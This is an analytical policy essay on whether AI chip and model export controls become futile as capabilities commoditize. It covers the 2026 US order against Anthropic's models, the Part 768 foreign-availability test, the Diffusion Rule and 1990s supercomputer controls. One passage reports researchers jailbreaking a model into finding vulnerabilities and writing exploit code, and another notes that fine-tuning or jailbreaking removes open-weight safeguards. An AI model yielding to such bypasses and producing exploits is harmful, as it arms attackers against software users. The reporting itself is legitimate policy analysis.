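# When widely available AI makes chip and model export controls futile

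## Denying AI chips and models, and what commoditization means

AI export controls keep AI chips, trained models or access to models from certain countries or users. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it also restricted two commercial models. These are denial controls, which work by withholding something and are pointless if the intended targets can get an equivalent elsewhere. By 2026 a number of developers, many of them Chinese, were offering capable models as free downloads. Some policy writers conclude that denial has become futile. Whether they are right depends a good deal on whether a government is withholding chips or models, and on what it hopes to gain.

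### Training, running and copying a model

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which specialized chips process vast amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. After training, anyone who has the weights can run the model on new inputs, which is called inference.

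Both steps need compute, meaning computing work or the chips that supply it. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer to a user. But popular services answer so many requests that most AI compute goes to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments can regulate AI through its hardware. It cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A chip shortage can therefore limit both the models that a country's companies can train and the number of people or automated tasks they can serve with any model, including one that somebody else trained.

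Developers distribute models in two main ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, directly or through a licensed host. Customers use the model on a website or connect their own software to it through an interface called an API. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. People often call such models "open source", but the OECD considers the phrase imprecise because a model also includes training code, documentation and datasets, much of which the developer may keep private.

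The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible, because people can keep sharing the model files and running them on their own machines whatever the developer later decides. The developer's safeguards are also weaker after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can get around them by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or jailbreaking (prompting the model in ways that defeat its restrictions). With a closed model, the developer can at least watch for such attempts and cut off accounts.

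Economists call a good excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Chips are both, because users must own a chip or rent time on it, the owner can disconnect a customer, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. A published weights file is neither, because each copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives an older example of the difficulty of controlling such goods, the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

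Private weights are harder to control than chips but easier to control than published files. A developer can guard them, but hackers or disloyal staff would need to steal them only once. The same study therefore rates the excludability of trained models as medium and that of compute as high. A narrow supply chain also makes compute easier for governments to control. When the study appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made.

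### Two objects of denial

The first controls were on chips. On October 7, 2022, the United States banned selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later. The restrictions focused on data-centre chips and left consumer products such as gaming chips largely alone, on the theory that a government should restrict a small set of technologies and enforce those restrictions strictly.

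The United States extended export controls to models later and more hesitantly than to chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined country-by-country caps on chip exports with controls on the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and for a year afterwards the United States appeared to have given up on restricting models.

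On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

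The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same, in effect arguing that the suspension was futile. It later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

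Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it tested only the behaviour in the Amazon report. In the same post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it was not claiming that all of the withheld capability was available elsewhere. A control can be futile for one of a model's capabilities and still be effective for others.

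The government relaxed the order for certain Mythos 5 partners on June 26 and lifted it on June 30. Access returned on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conditions, which were to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

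Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Sending one about a model was new, as was applying it to all foreigners everywhere.

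It is doubtful that US export rules cover remote use of a model. The rules apply to the "release" of technology, and a customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets text back and never sees the weights. Between 2009 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued three opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best answer the government might give, which rests on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The argument is that if enough prompts can extract a model's abilities, access amounts to a slow transfer. The essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with much work, reconstruct a program's source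 code from the compiled version, yet the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued over the order.

Whatever the courts decide, the episode changed how American developers release models. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration had still not published in October. According to an article in Lawfare, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This marketing claim does not establish that Sakana's model could replace Fable 5, but it points to a drawback of both model and chip controls, which is that customers who fear losing a supplier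 start looking for others.

### Three aims that often run together

The June order also shows how easily the purposes of a control get mixed up. Worry about a jailbreak, which any criminal might use, prompted the order, but its legal grounds included a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied equally to a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese general. Wide availability affects the problem of criminal misuse differently from the problem of foreign military-intelligence use.

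One purpose of denial is to keep dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists. The aim is to deny them a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, because such an attack would harm its victims even if better models existed by then. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this a fixed-capability target and argues that it is very hard to hold, because the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner compares this to a world where the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She would use restrictions mainly to buy time for preparing defences.

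Slowing a rival state is a different goal. The US chip controls were meant to do this from the start, mainly because of concern about Chinese military capability. A state already has skilled engineers and money, and it may want to run AI across its armed forces, intelligence services and industry, so the amount of AI it can use matters as well as the quality of its best model. A control could succeed by making the rival's effort later, smaller or more expensive, even if it never prevents the rival from getting a particular model.

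Governments may also want to keep a lead at the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. An essay in Just Security describes American technology strategy for most of a decade as an effort to preserve leadership by controlling access to the technologies on which it depends. Because a lead is relative, a country can keep it while its rival improves rapidly, provided it improves just as fast, and can lose it to a rival that no control has affected. Leads are also hard to measure, because public comparisons cover released models and the strongest developers hold some models back. Toner distinguishes this aim from preventing misuse. In Toner's view, chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the enormous clusters that frontier training requires.

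### Commoditization and the futility argument

A product becomes a commodity when many suppliers offer versions that buyers regard as interchangeable. Sellers then can't charge much more than their costs, because customers can go elsewhere. An AI capability is commoditized when many suppliers give it away or sell it at close to the cost of providing it. Open weights encourage this because any company with suitable chips can download a model and sell access to it without having paid for the training. Hosts therefore compete mainly on service and the price of compute.

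Parts of the AI market already looked commoditized in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, the five most heavily used in one week of July were all Chinese open-weight models, each from a different company. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. OpenRouter is built for switching between models, which attracts customers who care about price, so its rankings probably overstate the shift across the economy. An investor quoted in the same article expects open models to take 95% of business queries eventually, with the rest perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. AI for routine office work can be a commodity while AI that can do the hardest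 work is still scarce, and governments often want to withhold the AI that can do the hardest work.

Three signals help to tell how far commoditization has gone:

- Capability lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it, which the research group Epoch AI put at about four months on average in May 2026.
- Inference price is what a user pays to run a trained model, per million tokens (pieces of text) or per completed task.
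- The cost of training to a fixed level is what a developer must spend to build a model of a given capability from the beginning, and it falls as chips get cheaper and as algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of training compute, improves.

The simplest argument that export controls are futile is that a control is worth its costs only if it keeps its target from having something, or at least delays it. If the target can soon get an equivalent at a bearable price from a supplier outside the control's reach, the control withholds nothing, but sellers still lose sales and customers turn to other suppliers. US export law includes a version of this reasoning, called foreign availability. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) applies it to AI and urges policymakers to abandon export controls that miss their aims while doing serious unintended harm.

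The argument that controls are futile holds only when an equivalent of what the government is withholding is available. If a published model can already write a certain kind of malicious code, blocking foreigners from a closed model does not keep that ability from criminals, who can download the published one. But a published model is no substitute for a chip. Someone who wants to run a million copies still needs the hardware, and an essay in Lawfare observes that free weights are useless without other components that cost far more. That expense may be trivial for a lone attacker who needs one copy, but it could be the main constraint for a state that hopes to use AI throughout its economy.

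A free copy of last year's best model does not close a gap at the frontier. Denial may still protect the leading country's lead as long as its newest models can do things that no published model can, even if the same policy no longer keeps older capabilities from criminals. Khawam (2026) takes a similar middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

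## The legal test for a futile export control

US export law has long had a procedure for dropping controls on things that foreigners can already get elsewhere. The procedure, set out in Part 768 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, depends on a finding of foreign availability, which the Secretary of Commerce makes after an assessment by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It divides the question of whether a control is futile into parts that can be checked one at a time, though it wasn't written with AI in mind.

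### Four conditions, and the meaning of "ineffective"

Under BIS's definition, foreign availability exists when an item comparable in quality to the controlled one is available in fact to the country concerned, from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 768.1 Introduction* make these conditions stricter than they sound. A comparable item must have the characteristics given for the controlled item in the Commerce Control List, the official list of restricted goods and technology. It must also resemble that item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control. An item is available in fact to a country that makes it or can get it from a third country. A non-US source is a person outside US jurisdiction.

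"Ineffective" has a technical meaning too. Part 768 lists "controlled countries", including China, Russia and North Korea. The list is dated and still includes Estonia and Latvia. For these countries, a control is ineffective when keeping it would no longer restrict the supply of items that would add significantly to their military potential. Likewise, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs. A country could therefore count as well supplied if its armed forces had enough of an item, even if its companies were desperately short of it.

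A finding of foreign availability normally ends the control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 768.7 Procedures*, the president can keep the control for six months on national security grounds, and for up to twelve more after certifying to Congress that talks are making progress. The talks are with the governments of the supplying countries and aim to cut off the supply. If they fail, BIS must lift the licence requirement. This suits a machine tool from a single foreign factory, which a government can order to stop exporting. An open-weight release is irreversible, so talks could at most affect later releases.

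### Which controls the test covers

Part 768 applies only to items that the government controls for national security purposes. In export law, "national security" is one of several formal reasons for a control, and BIS used a different one for AI chips and model weights. In BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the licence requirements for both are under the heading "Regional stability". The June 2026 order against Anthropic rested partly on a provision about military-intelligence users, which belongs to a separate set of controls on end users. An exporter might reply that the purpose should count for more than the heading, since the rule's preamble, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes the 2025 controls as necessary to protect national security. On the ordinary reading, though, Part 768 does not cover these controls.

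BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* traces the procedure's legal basis to the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act, now in the Code's *CHAPTER 58*. The new act treats foreign availability more broadly and loosely. In its statement of policy, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally "less effective", and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

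Congress also told the Secretary of Commerce to set up a process for judging whether a foreign item is good enough and plentiful enough to make a control ineffective. This duty covers any item under the Act, whatever the formal reason for controlling it, so it would include AI chips. But Congress asked only for "a mechanism to address that disparity", which need not mean lifting the control. BIS's guidance for exporters still describes only the narrower national security procedure.

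The time an assessment takes is another difficulty. After an exporter files a claim and BIS opens an assessment, the Secretary has four months to decide and BIS has five months to publish the result. Epoch AI's estimate of the average capability lag in May 2026 was also about four months. By the time the Secretary ruled that no open-weight model matched a certain closed model, somebody might well have published an open-weight model that did.

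### The futility argument, premise by premise

The four conditions, plus one step that the regulation takes for granted, make an argument against a control:

1. Some other item does the job of the withheld item well enough to defeat the purpose of the control.
2. The target of the control can actually get that item.
3. The supplier is beyond the reach of the government that imposed the control.
4. The target can get as much of the item as it needs for the uses that the control is meant to prevent.
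5. A control that leaves its target so well supplied is not worth keeping.

If all five are true, the government should drop the control. Suppose the United States withholds a closed American model from Chinese users, and a Chinese developer publishes an open-weight one. Suppose the United States also withholds an American data-centre chip, and a Chinese factory makes a rival chip.

Whether the published model is good enough depends on what the government wants to prevent. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier of publicly released models. It roughly matched the newest closed models of the previous August but was not a general substitute for the current ones. If a control was meant to block a skill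 that models already had in August, DeepSeek's model may have been good enough to defeat it.

Comparing chips looks easier, because the control list sets numerical thresholds. The main one in the Diffusion Rule was a score of 4,800 for "total processing performance," a measure of a chip's computing speed. A foreign chip below the listed thresholds would fail the legal test of comparability even if a buyer could link several together to do the same work. A chip above them might still fail if it broke down sooner or was harder to maintain than the controlled chip.

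The item is easy to get in both examples. Anyone in China with an internet connection can download the model, and a chip made in a Chinese factory is already available in China. A country that had to import the chip would have more difficulty, since it would need a willing seller.

The supplier's location complicates the test. If an American company publishes a model, people abroad can copy the file and offer it themselves, and they are non-US sources, though a strict reader of Part 768 might say that no foreign availability exists because the original source is American. A chip made in a foreign factory can still be subject to US law, because "foreign direct product" rules extend US licence requirements to some goods that foreigners make with American technology or equipment. BIS's guidance therefore lists the use of US technology in the foreign item among the evidence an exporter should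 provide.

The two cases differ most on quantity. A published weights file meets the condition as soon as one person has downloaded it, since people can copy it without limit. For chips, quantity is the main question. A factory that makes a few thousand excellent processors a year can match the technology, but a country may need hundreds of times as many to train frontier models and serve millions of users. The guidance tells exporters to submit figures on foreign production and market demand, which would decide the question for a chip but have almost no bearing on a weights file.

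A country might make enough chips for its armed forces but far too few for its AI companies. Under Part 768's military benchmark, a control on further chips would then count as ineffective, even if it held back the country's whole AI industry. A defender of the control could answer that the army will use whatever the industry develops, so the industry's needs are military needs too. Much of the disagreement over chip controls depends on whether that answer is accepted, which the regulation does not settle.

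The last premise seems obvious, and it has official support. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a report for Congress, warns that controls on technology available from foreign sources may be ineffective and may put American companies at a disadvantage. Yet the president can override a finding of foreign availability and keep a control in place for up to eighteen months. Congress also includes protecting human rights among the purposes of export controls. A government might reasonably refuse to let its companies sell surveillance equipment to a dictator who can buy it elsewhere, simply because it does not want them to take part.

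### Added delay

Part 768 gives a yes-or-no answer about the present. Controls on AI usually work, if they work, by making the target wait. A better measure of their effect is added delay, the extra time that a capability stays out of the target's hands because of the control:

added delay = date the target gets the capability with the control − date it would have got it without the control

A control is futile for a given capability if it does not delay the target in getting that capability. The target being only slightly behind does not, by itself, show that the control is futile.

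Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January and a comparable open-weight model appears in May, a capability lag of four months. If the United States blocks a Chinese customer from the closed model in January, the customer has to wait until May for a comparable one, so the block also adds a delay of four months. If the United States imposes the same block in June, it adds no delay, because the customer can already download the open-weight model.

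For chip controls, the lag and the added delay can differ greatly. Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of performance eight months after American ones. If they would have been two months behind with unlimited American chips, the controls added six months. But they might have been eight months behind anyway, perhaps because they had less experience, and then the controls added nothing. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek is consistent with both possibilities. Telling them apart requires an estimate of how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the controls, which nobody can observe.

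A short lag limits the added delay. If a rival is one month behind, controls cannot have delayed it by more than a month in reaching that level, unless it would otherwise have been in the lead, but they may account for the whole month. Added delay can also be negative, if a control drives a country to build its own supply sooner than it otherwise would have.

### The Diffusion Rule's moving threshold

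When a capability lag lasts only a few months, an export control on a closed model soon stops adding delay. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the first US export control on model weights, BIS included a way for the control to lapse without a petition or a hearing.

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including those used in later rounds of training. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for recipients from a list of allied countries and presume denial for everyone else.

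Published weights were exempt because US export rules do not apply to published technology. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have posted them online for anyone to download without one. The exemption makes sense as a futility test, since restricting copies of a public file withholds nothing. But it did not address the danger of publishing the weights in the first place, although BIS had warned in the preamble that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

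A second exemption covered closed models that open ones had overtaken. A closed model's weights needed no licence if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. The threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or that amount, whichever was higher.

The table shows how this would have worked for two closed models, A (trained with 2 × 10^26 operations) and B (trained with 5 × 10^26). It assumes that matching the best open-weight model takes as many operations as its developer used to train it.

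| Operations used for the best open-weight model | Threshold | Closed model A | Closed model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Needs a licence |
| 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |

Each open release raises the threshold without any action by BIS. A developer could classify its own model using BIS's guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, or it could ask BIS to confirm that the model was exempt.

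The rule also exempted weights derived from a published model, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. After the last release in the table, that limit would have been 1.5 × 10^26 operations, more than the original threshold for an entire model.

BIS included no such clause for chips. Their performance thresholds were fixed numbers that did not depend on what foreign factories could make. Most countries also had a cap on quantity. The standard cap was 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 165,000 chips at the 4,800 threshold.

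### When operations stand in for capability

The moving threshold works only while training operations are a good guide to what a model can do. Suppose a developer with better algorithms publishes a model that equals B but took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Anyone can now download B's equivalent, so the control on B is futile. But B still needs a licence, because the threshold stays at 10^26 operations and B's developer used five times that many.

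The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations needs no licence even if it is far better than anything the public can download. Anthropic says some of its 2026 frontier models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. US officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they set export thresholds by computer speed.

The clause's wording made matters worse because it referred to the operations "needed" to train a model as capable as the best published one, and that number falls as algorithms improve. Training an open-weight model might take 3 × 10^26 operations in January, but by December a developer could match it with 1.5 × 10^26. Read literally, the clause would then lower the threshold, and model A would need a licence again even though its free equivalent was still online.

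Counting the operations the open developer actually used would avoid this, but wasteful training would then widen the exemption. If a developer used 10^27 operations to train a model that was barely the best open-weight model, every closed model trained with fewer would be exempt, including efficient ones that were much more capable. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight model. That would have been a better rule than the one BIS wrote, since it compares capability directly.

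Even a direct comparison can mislead if it uses the wrong measure. BIS proposed comparing models by their average score on widely used benchmark tests. A closed model could be ordinary on that average and still be the best available at finding software vulnerabilities. Part 768 handles this better because it compares the attributes that matter to the purpose of the control. But it also requires a comparable item to have the characteristics on the control list. If the list defines a model by 10^26 training operations, a foreign model trained with fewer might not count as comparable, however capable it was.

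The clause was never tested in practice. When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports.

### Open-weight models in the 2026 framework

The Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which it showed to AI companies on August 4, 2026, does not cover open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and gives the government 30 days to review them before release. People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models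 after release.

The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests that a safety review of an open-weight model would have little effect, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. That is a good reason not to rely on safeguards, but a weaker reason to skip the review, because the developer can still decide before release to keep the model private.

The exclusion is also a cruder test of futility than the Diffusion Rule's. Under that rule, BIS would have exempted a closed model once an open model matched it. The framework exempts all open models, however capable, and because its terms are undefined, it sets no fixed point at which the existence of an open rival would exempt a closed model from review.

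The exclusion may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that any limits on the use of Chinese models in the United States are part of a separate negotiation. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms.

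## US supercomputer export controls, 1995 to 2006

The relaxation of US supercomputer export controls is the best-documented case of a state deciding that computing power had become too common to withhold. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep fast computers out of weapons programmes in countries such as Russia and China, but ordinary computers were catching up with the ones it controlled. Between 1995 and 2006 the government sponsored two studies of which computers it could still keep from other countries and repeatedly raised its limits, while Congress's auditors issued a series of critical reports.

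*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the first of the two studies, traces the policy back to the 1940s. For most of the Cold War, the United States controlled the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. That became impractical once manufacturers around the world were selling personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of them. Supercomputers stayed under control. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports, and in 1991 they adopted a common threshold of 195 MTOPS, which they agreed to raise to 1,500 at the end of 1993.

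MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's score from its hardware specifications, mainly the time its processors took to execute instructions and the length of the numbers they handled. A formula combined the scores of several processors in one machine. Officials didn't have to run a program to get the score, so they could easily apply it to any design. But it left out memory, the speed of most data transfers and other features that can determine whether a computer suits a particular job. In 1998 a personal computer with a Pentium II chip scored about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. That was twice the level that had defined a supercomputer five years earlier.

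### A lower and an upper limit

The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the 1995 study, and its authors had about three months to do it. They began with three premises that must all be true if a control on computers is to make sense:

1. Some tasks of great importance to national security are impossible, or go badly, without high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to carry out those tasks.
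3. High-performance computers have features that let a government control them effectively.

The control has no purpose if either of the first two is false, and it cannot achieve its purpose if only the third is false.

The study then turned the premises into two numbers on the MTOPS scale. The lower limit is the highest performance that a government cannot keep the target from getting. The upper limit is the performance needed for the least demanding of the important military uses above that level. A useful threshold has to lie between them. A threshold below this range covers computers that the target can get anyway, and one above it lets through computers that the target needs for its weapons.

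Goodman and colleagues set the lower limit at the performance of the best computers available in countries of concern or of the best Western computers that were too common or too mobile to track, whichever was higher. The Western figure was higher because American workstations with several processors had overtaken nearly all the supercomputers built in Russia, China and India. Those countries were also increasingly building their supercomputers by linking Western processors. On this analysis, the main threat to the control was American goods getting out through ordinary trade.

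Whether a government could track a computer depended on its size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and how easily the owner could upgrade it. One of the main examples was the Silicon Graphics Challenge, of which the company had sold several thousand, many through third parties. A buyer could get a small version, below the control threshold, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add processor boards until it was as fast as a machine that needed a licence. The study assumed that such models became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale, once a second-hand market had developed.

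This put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, with a projected rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 (GAO's summaries give 7,000) and to more than 16,000 before 2000.

To find the upper limit, they asked people who did military computing for the smallest computer that could handle each job, then looked up its score. One group of uses, including radar imaging and infrared tracking from ships, needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, needed 10,000 to 15,000. These requirements tend to fall because better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations. The lower limit rises, so the gap between the limits narrows. The table compares the study's forecasts with the requirements of the two groups, assuming those requirements stay at their 1995 levels.

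| Date | Lower limit (MTOPS) | Uses needing 7,000–8,000 | Uses needing 10,000–15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Deniable | Deniable |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | Partly deniable | Deniable |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Not deniable | Not deniable |

Once the lower limit exceeds the performance that every important use needs, no viable threshold is left, because any number low enough to block one of those uses would also cover machines that nobody can control. The paper did not present this as inevitable, because it forecast new and more demanding uses. It also described how the policy could collapse if the world's fastest computers became little more than bundles of ordinary parts, since no controllable machines would then remain above the threshold.

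By 1995, export controls could no longer prevent many uses of supercomputers, including the design of a nuclear weapon that would explode, which was one of the original reasons for the controls. The paper still recommended keeping a threshold and reviewing it at least once a year. It argued that the policy could also succeed without stopping a country outright, by forcing that country to accept more cost, delay and uncertainty.

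Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and found that controls were still viable but much weaker. It was getting hard to name an extremely important use that a country of concern would probably pursue and that a lack of controllable computers would seriously hold back.

### GAO's objections

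The Clinton administration relied heavily on the first study when it relaxed the rules in January 1996. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies in tier 1 to countries such as Iran and North Korea in tier 4. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in tier 3, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there. Commerce approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997.

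Members of Congress were alarmed to learn that American computers, including 17 that had gone illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory, had reached Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice when selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and required the president to justify any later increase in that threshold.

In September 1998 GAO reported that the 1995 study had no empirical evidence for its central claim, that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were vague. It said a company loses track of its products at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units, and it described the cost of tracking as intolerable without estimating it. It also presumed that computers would leak to countries of concern, but the government agencies GAO asked had no evidence that any such country had upgraded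 an American machine in violation of the rules.

Officials didn't follow the study consistently either. They could not explain why they had set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable.

GAO also objected that nobody had worked out what countries of concern would do with the computers. The study's sponsors had asked for that analysis, but its principal author said the government's data were too poor, so the upper limit was based only on American military uses. The Energy Department did assess nuclear weapons uses, two and a half years after the decision. It found that China's programme had the most to gain, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing, and that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their May 1998 tests. This is compatible with the Stanford view that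 nuclear weapons design was already beyond control, because a personal computer is enough to design a crude bomb, while faster machines help countries with test data refine advanced weapons.

GAO then checked foreign availability and concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third gave no usable figures. One German company had made several sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, but Germany and Japan both had export controls similar to the American ones. The best Russian and Indian machines reached about 2,000 MTOPS and China's about 2,500, apart from a new Chinese model with an unconfirmed score of 13,000. American manufacturers told GAO that they had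 lost no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors.

William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, replied at a hearing on the day the report came out. He said foreign availability had mattered in the Cold War but "now makes little sense" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, hearing transcript, 1999). Companies had already sold thousands of computers of 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Many of the countries that bought them did not control resale, and some second-hand machines were for sale over the internet. Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then what was dangerous, the reverse of the order GAO wanted. He said an office PC could be used to design a nuclear weapon, but no one could do much about PCs.

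Reinsch was right that a control can fail even if no foreigner makes the product, because the target may be able to buy it from the controlling country's own customers. A test that counts only foreign suppliers will miss this. But how badly the control fails depends on how many machines the target gets this way, how long that takes and how much it pays. Neither Commerce nor the Stanford study had measured any of these.

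The administration relied on the same argument when it raised the thresholds in July 1999. It told Congress that the newly decontrolled computers had militarily significant uses, such as designing advanced aircraft and submarine-detection sensors, but were too widely available to control. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) testified to the Senate on GAO's behalf that the auditors could not assess this claim, because export control laws and regulations did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable" and the studies that officials cited gave no measurable criteria.

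### Clusters of ordinary computers

In August 2000 the president announced a single threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for all tier 3 buyers. Officials expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and they set the limit just above that.

Four months later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because of clustering, which means connecting many ordinary computers to work on a task together. Engineers had built clusters from readily available components with scores of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The expertise was available worldwide, including in China and India. One Indian computer facility was already advertising a clustered system, although it was on a US list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The licence requirement for fast machines could not stop such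 a buyer from linking many slower ones.

GAO had criticised the administration in 1998 for loosening controls on thin evidence, and it did not recommend abolishing them now. It wanted a panel of experts to look for alternatives and the Defense Department to decide what countermeasures the military needed. It also faulted the president's latest report to Congress for discussing clusters without mentioning that they had passed the new threshold. The report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

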